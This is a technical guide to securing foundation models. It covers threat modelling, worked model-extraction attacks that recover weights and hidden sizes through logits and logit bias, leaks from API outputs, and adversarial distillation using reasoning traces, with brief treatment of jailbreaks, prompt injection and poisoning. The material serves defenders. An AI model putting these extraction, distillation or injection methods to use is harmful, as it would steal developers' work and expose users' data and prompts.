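# Securing foundation models against extraction, adversarial inputs and biased training data

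## Decide what to protect and from whom

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and many others adapt for their own uses. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models, and a weakness in one model affects every product built on it. Outsiders can copy a model's behaviour by querying it. Crafted inputs can make it err or break its rules. Skewed training data can make it treat people unfairly or misjudge claims, even without an attack. Which of these problems a defender should work on depends on what the defender owns and who might want it, which in turn depend on how developers build and distribute models.

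### From training data to a running service

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text, much of it gathered from the internet, and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters. These numbers make up the model together with its architecture, the design that fixes how they combine. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No staff can read that much, so developers know only roughly what their training data contains.

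A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including text its developer does not want it to produce. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, makes the model useful and curbs the unwanted output. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate and then compare sample answers. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This training curbs harmful abilities but does not reliably erase them, and some attackers try to restore them.

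The developer then chooses how to release the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. With an API, customers send inputs to a hosted model and receive outputs without getting the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API. Other companies build on the model by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), connecting it to documents, or turning it into an agent that can browse the web and run code. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so it cannot reliably tell the operator's command from a sentence on a web page.

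What comes back through an API varies as well. For every position in its output the model computes logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns a token's logit z into a probability p:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all tokens j

The software picks the next token according to these probabilities. An API may return only the resulting text, or it may also return the logarithms of some of the probabilities. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log p(i) = z(i) − C, where C is the same for every token at that position. Log probabilities therefore reveal the logits up to a constant, which is much more than the text reveals. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that precedes the answer. A visible trace would give a rival richer training material than the answer alone, and several providers now hide it.

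### Asset, attacker, access, harm

A threat model describes what an organization has to protect, from whom, what the attacker can reach, and what goes wrong if the attack succeeds. Assets come first because they differ between organizations. A developer that serves its own model through an API owns weights that were expensive to train and wants to keep them secret. A bank that rents the same model for customer service doesn't own the weights, but it has to protect the customer records the assistant can look up, the system prompt, and the accuracy of the assistant's answers. A developer that has published its weights no longer needs to protect them from extraction, but it has to assume that attackers have the whole model.

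The attacker may be a rival company, a user seeking a forbidden answer, or a stranger who never uses the product. The stranger is easy to overlook, but can attack through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. The victim is then often the user.

The analysis depends mainly on what the attacker can access. The most basic kind of access is a customer account that takes prompts and returns text. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access and note that it varies with whether log probabilities accompany the text and how many settings the customer controls. One such setting is a logit bias, a number that the software adds to the logits of tokens the customer picks. Access to the weights lets an attacker do far more. He can compute how each change to an input shifts the output, search for adversarial inputs where the developer cannot watch, and fine-tune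 the model's refusals away. A fine-tuning API gives some of that power without handing over the weights. Access to training data lets an attacker influence what the model learns. An attacker with none of these may still control a web page, an email or a document that the model will read in use, which the NIST taxonomy lists separately as resource control.

Security researchers grade attackers' knowledge in a similar way. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the system returns, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but testers adopt them to see how a defence holds up in the worst case. An attacker who extracts a good copy of a model through text-only access can then study the copy as a white-box attacker would. Adversarial inputs found on an open-weight model can also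 work on closed ones, so keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than it seems to.

A team needs to describe each harm in enough detail to rank it. In a successful jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, but the harm comes from what someone does with the answer. The team should therefore list a jailbreak that produces working malware separately from one that produces a rude poem.

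| Threat | Asset | Attacker | Access needed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Secret weights; behaviour that was costly to train | Rival developer, or someone preparing another attack | Text is enough to imitate behaviour; logits or log probabilities reveal more about the weights | Lost investment; a copy outside the owner's control, open to study |
| Adversarial inputs | Correct and permitted behaviour; data and tools within the model's reach | User (jailbreak) or third party (prompt injection) | Text, or control of something the model reads; weights make the search easier | Dangerous answers, leaked data, unauthorised actions |
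| Training-data bias | Fair and accurate treatment of people, groups and claims | None needed; sometimes a poisoner or an opportunist | None; a poisoner needs a way into the training data | Wrong or unequal decisions, repeated in every product built on the model |

### Model extraction and three other kinds of theft

The phrase "model theft" can cover four different acts, and a defence against one may do nothing about the rest.

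Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or reproducing its behaviour by querying it through the same interface that paying customers use. The attacker gets an approximation. Vassilev and colleagues report results by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible, and that even building a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. These results give a model's owner limited reassurance, because a rival has little need for an equivalent model if it can sell one that does the same job nearly as well. In a distillation campaign, a company trains its own model on another's outputs to get such an approximation.

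An intruder or a dishonest employee can steal a model by copying its weight files. This gives them the exact model without a single query, so limits on API use don't prevent it. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity, but it counts some hardware attacks as model extraction, such as reading a network's parameters from the electromagnetic signals of the chip that runs it. A defender would do better to group these attacks with the theft of weight files, since the remedy is to secure the hardware.

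Some attacks try to recover training data. An attacker may get the model to reveal email addresses or phone numbers it has memorised, or may try only to establish whether one person's record was in the data, which is called membership inference. The victim is often a person or publisher whose material the developer used. These attacks show most clearly that different threats need different defences. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model, also limits how well membership inference can work. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data but not the model.

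Unlike a model's weights, a system prompt is part of the text the model reads, and it can leak in a single reply. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. The company that wrote the prompt bears the loss, and it is often not the model's developer. A common countermeasure compares each reply with the prompt before releasing it. This works only because the operator knows the prompt's exact wording, and there is no equivalent check for protecting a model's behaviour.

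### Bias needs no attacker

Biased training data can cause harm even when the attacker column of the table is empty. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applications, and the model's training text seldom mentions women as engineers. The model may rank women lower even though nobody attacked it or broke a rule, and the logs look normal. Rate limits, account bans and alarms for suspicious queries won't catch this, because they all depend on some user behaving differently from the rest.

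Biased training data is a security problem as well as a quality problem, though many security teams treat it only as the latter. A skew in the data tends to produce the same kind of error repeatedly, so other people can learn to predict the error and exploit it. For example, an applicant who discovers that a model that ranks applications favours certain wording can paste it in. Someone can also plant a skew through data poisoning, for instance by buying lapsed web domains to which a training dataset still points. Planted and accidental skews may look the same from the outside, so testing for skew gives some protection against both. However, ordinary tests would probably miss a skew that appears only in response to a hidden trigger.

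Defences against the other threats can also make bias worse. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a system optimised for robustness to adversarial inputs may become less accurate and less fair across groups, and it may be impossible to maximise robustness, accuracy and fairness at once. A team that hardens a model without repeating its bias tests will not know whether the model has become less fair.

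### How three schemes sort the threats

Several published schemes already list threats and can serve as a starting point. They categorize threats differently, and none of the three compared here has a separate entry for accidental bias in a foundation model.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Model extraction counts as a privacy compromise because the field uses "privacy" for a model's secrets as well as people's. The index of attacks on generative AI omits model extraction, although the diagram and the text both include it. Jailbreaks serve a goal called misuse enablement. Prompt injection appears under several goals because a planted instruction can disable a service, falsify an answer or leak data. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so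 the taxonomy covers deliberately planted bias, as data poisoning, but not accidental bias. They also don't address how an organisation should weigh the risks, so the taxonomy supplies the vocabulary for a threat model and most of its access levels, but not a ranking of the risks.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) instead sorts threats by where they occur in the system. Its framework, MAESTRO, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides a system of AI agents into seven layers. Layer 1 is the foundation model, and the threats listed there are adversarial examples, model stealing, backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), membership inference, data poisoning, and reprogramming a model for a malicious task. Layer 1 includes bias only as something poisoning can cause, so it doesn't cover bias that a model learns from honestly collected data.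 The security layer also lists bias, but there it refers to AI security agents that leave some systems less protected than others.

Layer 1 also doesn't name jailbreaks or prompt injection, which come up later in a catalogue of agent designs. In the data layer, Huang combines reconstructing training data and stealing the model in one entry, although they call for different defences. His framework is stronger as a method. The user breaks the system into layers, lists the threats in each, looks for attacks that cross between layers, ranks everything by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, carries them out and keeps monitoring. A later guide to the MAESTRO layers adds useful opening questions for layer 1, such as whether the model is hosted or self-run and whether anyone can fine-tune it. It also includes the question of whether biases amplify across layers, but doesn't identify a layer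 where they start.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks into four classes by the direction of influence between data and models. Data-to-data attacks remove protections from data, such as watermarks. Data-to-model attacks include poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks. Model-to-data attacks recover or identify training data, and model-to-model attacks are extraction. The scheme separates the two kinds of theft that Huang merges. It also shows how one attack can help another. Poisoning can make a model leak more about whose records were in its training data, and an extracted copy can help an attacker craft adversarial inputs. One attack can also hinder another, as when a backdoor makes a later extraction less effective. Wang and Luan set classical adversarial examples aside because other surveys cover them well. They don't list bias either.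 Skewed data that distorts a model would fit the data-to-model direction, but all their classes describe an attacker's actions, and accidental bias involves no attacker.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) draws the same line, explicitly excluding bias and toxicity in models that are not agents. It also fairly criticises lists organised by type of attack. A mathematically optimised perturbation and a poisoned document in an agent's memory can both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first needs a defence in the model and the second needs one in the memory store. This supports using a layered scheme such as MAESTRO to decide where a control goes, even if the NIST terms are better for describing what the attacker can do. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) takes a wider view, covering security alongside bias, privacy,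 uncertainty and explainability, and how they interact.

A taxonomy of attacks can reasonably leave out accidental bias, but a checklist for protecting a model should include it. Anyone who starts from one of these schemes has to add an entry that lists the groups or claims at risk, the decisions that depend on the model, and a test that would reveal the bias.

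## Work out how much of a model its API reveals

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers still reveals some information about them, because the API uses those weights to calculate every answer. If the model is small and the answers are precise, a customer can work backwards from the answers to the weights. Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a large language model. In 2024, however, two research groups used ordinary settings on commercial APIs to work out the width of language models, and one group recovered the last layer of two of them almost completely. Providers have since restricted those settings, which makes the APIs somewhat less useful to honest customers.

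### Solving for the weights of a small model

Logistic regression, one of the simplest machine-learning models, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum t into a probability:

t = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Anyone who sees the exact p can undo the last step, because t = ln(p / (1 − p)). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that each query then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. The model has d + 1 unknowns (d weights and the constant), so d + 1 queries are enough, provided no equation follows from the others.

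Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income and debt, both rescaled so that zero is average, and returns the probability that an applicant will repay. A customer invents three applicants and sends them in:

| Income x₁ | Debt x₂ | Probability returned | t | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

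Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The customer now has the whole model and no longer needs to pay for predictions.

Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy yes-or-no models that they had trained on public datasets. The queries would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The cost of copying a model doesn't depend on how much data its owner collected to train it.

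Returning less precise probabilities gives only partial protection. Rounding them to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on models with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack using only the predicted class. Even with only the predicted class, the team could copy linear models by searching for inputs where the answer flips from yes to no, though this took about 50 times as many queries. The owner of a small classifier, such as a fraud score that runs beside a language model, should therefore expect rounding to make copying harder but not to prevent it.

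### Why this does not scale to a deep network

In a deep network, each layer transforms the output of the one before it, with a non-linear function in between. The unknown weights of one layer therefore multiply those of the next, and the equations are no longer linear. An attacker has to guess all the weights, compare the resulting predictions with the recorded answers, and adjust the weights repeatedly. This process can settle on a wrong solution. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknowns, far fewer than the billions in a modern language model. With 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 98 per cent of test cases. With 11,125 queries, or five per unknown, agreement rose above 99.9 per cent.

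Size is one of several obstacles to extracting a whole language model. The best attacks on small networks change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes, but customers of a language model can send only whole tokens, so they can't make such slight changes. The known attacks also can't handle attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the tokens in a text to one another, and they need more precise outputs than APIs return. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists these obstacles to explain why it targets a single layer.

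An attacker cannot recover the exact weights of many kinds of network by querying them, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights going into one unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged, so no query can distinguish the two versions. At best, an attacker can get a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output for every input.

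Building an equivalent copy of a model can also be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy, where p is the number of values an input can take. With k = 10 and image pixels that take 256 values, an attacker needs about 10²⁴ queries for a network only 30 units wide. These networks are designed to be hard to copy, with an output of zero everywhere except in a tiny region that the attacker has to find by chance. Ordinary networks may be easier, and the same team recovered the weights of two-layer networks directly when given very precise outputs. The NIST taxonomy's statement that building an equivalent copy is NP-hard is a little loose. The theorem is that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known.

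### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two more modest goals for attackers who don't need an equivalent copy. Accuracy measures how often the copy gets the right answer, and fidelity measures how often it gives the same answer as the original, including mistakes. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5 messages out of 100, and a copy misclassifies 5 different ones. Both are 95 per cent accurate, but they agree on only 90 messages. A copy with perfect fidelity would misclassify the same 5 messages as the original.

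How useful a partial copy of a model is depends on what the attacker wants it for. A rival that wants to sell a competing product needs accuracy, and its copy doesn't have to repeat the original's mistakes. A spammer needs fidelity, meaning close agreement with the original, mistakes included, because he plans to find messages that fool the copy and send them past the original. Training on the model's answers can produce an accurate copy, but high fidelity is harder to reach that way. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copier had all the original's training data and training settings, and the copy still agreed with the original at most 93.4 per cent of the time.

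### The rank of a language model's outputs

The 2024 attack reached neither goal, but it recovered a small part of a large model with high precision by exploiting a property of the last layer of nearly all language models.

Before a language model picks the next token, its earlier layers boil the text so far down to a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give the logits:

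z = W g

A different prompt changes g but not W. The hidden size h is also much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192.

Multiplying W by g adds up the h columns of W in proportions set by g. Every logit vector is therefore a mixture of the same h columns, so all logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most h dimensions, however large the vocabulary. If an attacker sends n prompts and places the n logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = W H, where H holds the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none can be built from the others. The rank of Q can't exceed h, and with enough varied prompts it almost always reaches h. The attacker keeps sending prompts until the rank stops growing, and takes that rank as the hidden size.

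A toy model with four tokens and h = 2 shows this. Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "runs" and (1, −1) for "sleeps". Three prompts produce the hidden vectors in the second column, which the attacker can't see, and the logits to the right of them, which he can:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | cat | dog | runs | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
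| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| C | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Each prompt gives four numbers, so three prompts could have given three independent vectors. But C is twice A minus B in every column, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B. The rank stays at 2, so h = 2.

The attacker can also use the table to learn about W. The logit for "runs" is always the sum of those for "cat" and "dog", and the logit for "sleeps" is always their difference, as in the rows of W. But the attacker can't learn the scale and direction of the hidden numbers. If the developer doubled every entry in W and halved every hidden vector, the logits would be the same. In general, W g = (W G)(G⁻¹ g) for any invertible h × h matrix G, so the attacker recovers W G rather than W, which is what "up to a linear transformation" means. For a model with a large vocabulary, G has far fewer entries than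 W.

Real models round their calculations, and the rounding errors make every column look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the singular values of Q, which measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and look for the point where they drop sharply. They tested this on six open models, whose true sizes are public. For five of them, the estimated size was exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

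### What the attack of 2024 recovered

No commercial API that the team knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and also let customers set a logit bias, and the two settings together were enough. A large bias B lifts any chosen token i into the top five. If R is the token that was likeliest to begin with, and y stands for the log probabilities that come back, then

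z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

The constant that separates log probabilities from logits is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out. Each query yields four new logits relative to R, and the attacker gets the full vector by working through the vocabulary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same weakness, discovered independently, and gives a figure of 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. To find only the hidden size h, an attacker needs logits for slightly more than h tokens per prompt.

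With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted; estimated at $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, not published | $200 | Not attempted; estimated at $2,000 |
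| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, not published | $800 | Not attempted; estimated at $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. According to one passage in the paper, the team recovered the last layer of all five models, but the results table marks that step as not carried out for three of them, to protect their weights. Finlayson and colleagues, who had no such confirmation, found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650 for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They guessed that the true size was 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up.

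The attack recovered none of the other layers. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to go further, because the layers below are non-linear, and they know of no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. The hidden size gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which developers like to keep secret, but a rival can't build a product from that number. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge that complete parameter recovery remains impractical for models with billions of parameters, which fits this evidence. They overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that commercial models' capabilities are cheap to steal.

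### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Removing the logit bias setting stops the attack. A provider can instead replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, which keeps one of its uses. It can also stop customers from combining logit bias with log probabilities, but this only makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model picks it, then work out the logit from the bias required. Adding enough noise to the logits also works, but it makes them less useful. A developer could also widen the last layer with decoy dimensions, so that the attacker measures the wrong size.

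Finlayson and colleagues doubted that providers should close the gap. Almost every model's outputs lie in a different subspace, so customers can use the subspace to check which model they are getting. If the logits change while the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has retrained the last layer or swapped the model. This is a serious argument because knowing the hidden size helps a rival so little. It is strongest for customers who need to show that they are still using the model they tested. A provider could meet that need by giving auditors access that it withholds from the public.

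Researchers' accounts of the restrictions that followed differ slightly. In June 2025, OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the log probability of the most likely token, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. By October, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider giving any access to log probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers now return only the log probability of the chosen token and have withdrawn logit bias. Settings evidently differ between models and change over time. A team that wants to know what its own service reveals should test every endpoint and model version it runs,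 including old ones kept for a few customers.

### What still leaks

Ellis and colleagues studied what an attacker can learn from only the log probability of the token the model sampled. Their method, NightVision, sends thousands of meaningless prompts that almost any token could follow, and samples each one up to a million times. It then drops some prompts and keeps only the tokens that came up for all the rest. This gives a complete table of log probabilities, so the rank analysis can proceed roughly as before.

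On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated hidden size was off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models. A reasonable estimate typically took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and a provider that monitors accounts ought to notice such a customer. The team did not test the method on a commercial API.

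NightVision also uses response times. When a model reads a long prompt and writes almost nothing, the time it takes is roughly

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · h + α

where L is the number of layers and ℓ the length of the prompt. The attacker estimates α and β from open models, measures T on the target, and solves for L. For models with at least three billion parameters, depth and total size came out wrong by about 50 per cent on average, even when the attacker knew the true hidden size. A commercial service, with unknown hardware and other customers' requests in the queue, would probably be harder to measure.

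A model's text output alone also reveals something about its size. Storing facts takes parameters, so a model that can recall many obscure facts must have at least a certain number of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) put up to 1,400 factual questions to 201 models and estimated the size of the closed ones from their scores. It gives ranges instead of single figures, and only lower bounds for models that often refuse to answer. Restricting access to log probabilities does not affect this method.

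The newer work also gives a better reason to restrict log probabilities than keeping the architecture secret, which is that they can reveal a model's inputs. The attack in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* reconstructs a hidden prompt from them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 logits contain information about an input that the user's question didn't ask for, although predictions from so few were only better than chance. These leaks can hurt the company that wrote the prompt or the person whose data the model has read, even if the attacker recovers no weights.

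Embedding APIs pose a different problem because their output, a list of numbers that represents a text for use in search, is itself the product. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained copies on the output of commercial embedding models and matched their search quality for less than $300. The copies reproduced the models' behaviour and not their weights, but the difference may not matter to the owner.

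### A checklist of API outputs

A provider that wants to protect its last layer should withdraw logit bias first, since every cheap attack depends on it. A provider more concerned about hidden prompts should consider withdrawing log probabilities. The table applies to models whose weights are secret; for an open-weight model, only the leaks about prompts and inputs matter.

| Output or setting | What it reveals | What honest users lose without it |
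|---|---|---|
| Text | Behaviour that a rival can train on; a rough range for the model's size | The service itself |
| Log probability of the chosen token | A rough hidden size, at very high cost | A measure of how confident the model was |
| Top log probabilities | Clues to hidden prompts and inputs; with logit bias, the hidden size and the last layer | Confidence in alternative answers; evidence of unannounced model changes |
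| Logit bias | The logit of any token, even without log probabilities, for about four queries each | Control over format and wording; a list of forbidden tokens replaces part of it |
| Embeddings | Enough to train a copy with similar search quality | The service itself |
| Token counts | How the model splits text, and the length of any text the provider adds (Carlini and colleagues report seven extra tokens per query for gpt-3.5-turbo) | A way to check bills and stay within length limits |
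| Response time | Rough depth and total size, once the attacker has the hidden size | Speed, if the provider adds delays to hide it |

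## Judge what a rival gains by training on a model's outputs

A company that wants to sell a competing product wants another model's skills and has little use for its last layer. It can acquire some of those skills through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers that any paying customer receives. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the one that trains on them is the student. Since 2024, researchers have shown that a modest number of well-chosen answers can greatly improve a student at mathematics, especially when the answers include the reasoning behind them. American developers now accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission, through millions of requests. The public evidence about who sent the requests is stronger than the evidence about what the senders gained.

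### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its small coding model to repair faulty programs. It starts by choosing prompts, here 20,000 faulty functions, each with tests that a correct version would pass. The prompts largely determine what the small model will learn. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills through what it asks and how often. The prompts can come from public exercises or the company's own customers, and the teacher model can also write new ones.

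The company then sends each function to the teacher twice and stores the 40,000 repairs. It runs the tests and discards every repair that fails, along with any refusals and duplicates, leaving, say, 28,000. This filtering matters because a student learns mistakes as readily as good work. It costs little for code and mathematics, where software can check the answers. For legal advice or essays, the company has to trust the teacher's answers or pay someone to judge them.

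Finally, the company fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … n

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher produced, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token with p = 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with p = 0.9 adds only 0.1. Pretraining uses the same calculation on other text, so the company needs no special tools. Text alone is enough to train the student, but if the API also returns log probabilities, the student can learn from the teacher's second and third most likely tokens.

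Much distillation is legitimate. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI, which sells a tool for distilling custom models. Adversarial distillation uses the same steps without permission from the original model's owner, so a single request seldom shows which kind is happening.

### Using the teacher as a grader

The teacher can also score several answers that the student generates for each prompt, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the student generates four repairs and the teacher gives them 9, 6, 6 and 3 points out of 10. One common method subtracts the average of 6 from each score, which leaves +3, 0, 0 and −3. Training then makes the tokens of the first repair more probable and those of the last one less probable.

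*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, had Anthropic's Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude served as the scoring model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that other distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks for the student model to practise on, as well as answers.

Grading is hard to defend against because the teacher may return only a number, in which case hiding its reasoning doesn't help. The student also learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to solve problems the teacher's way. It could even outperform the teacher on some tasks, because recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one.

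### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

A student model trained only on the answer to 17 × 24 = 408 gets a token or two to learn from, and nothing that shows it how to do the next multiplication. A reasoning trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adds them and checks the total gives it dozens of tokens, each of which adds a term to the loss. The student learns to choose the next step, including when to go back and correct an error. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, accordingly describes traces as a prime target.

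Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested how much of a trace is needed to train a student. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers and had other models shorten them to between 9 and 21 per cent of their original length. Students trained on the full traces were the most accurate at every model size and with both teachers. But training on the shortened traces took only 12 to 30 per cent as many tokens, and the resulting students wrote outputs 3 to 19 times shorter. A rival that cares about running costs might accept the lower accuracy.

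A rival can still obtain reasoning traces to train on when a provider hides the originals. Most providers that hide traces still show a summary, and a rival can train another model to write a plausible trace from the summary and the answer. The rival can also ask the teacher model to write one. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a trace may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

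### What students have learned from their teachers

Early results suggested that a rival gains little from distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the fine-tuned models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. On targeted tests, though, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its accuracy, and the style had impressed the raters. The team concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data.

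Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of samples distilled from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and got strong results on difficult mathematics. They warned that many supposed replications of o1 relied on distillation without disclosing it. In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, two families of open-weight models. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes the method as plain fine-tuning on about 800,000 filtered solutions, with no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 per cent of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a base model of the same size that it trained directly with reinforcement learning.

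A student may need far fewer examples than that. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuned model, with an added technique that extends its reasoning before it answers, beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent.

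These results are consistent with the findings of 2023, because the later students started out stronger and their developers had already trained them on a great deal of mathematics. A thousand traces can teach a model to work through a problem at length and check its steps, but they can't teach it mathematics. The tests also mostly covered problems with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about factual knowledge, which was the weak point of the 2023 students. Very small students don't always benefit from a strong teacher's long traces and may learn better from simpler ones. A rival therefore has the most to gain if it has a narrow goal and already has a good base model, which it can't get from another model's API outputs.

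### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

OpenAI has tested whether hiding a model's traces limits what a rival gains by training on its outputs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study that started each training run from the same pretrained student. One version of the student learned from what customers normally see: the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other also learned from the teacher's exact traces. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know how much more cyber capability the student would gain from the exact traces.

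After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student trained on exact traces did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's wire report, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, mentions the advantage of exact traces at high computing power but omits the reversal at lower levels.

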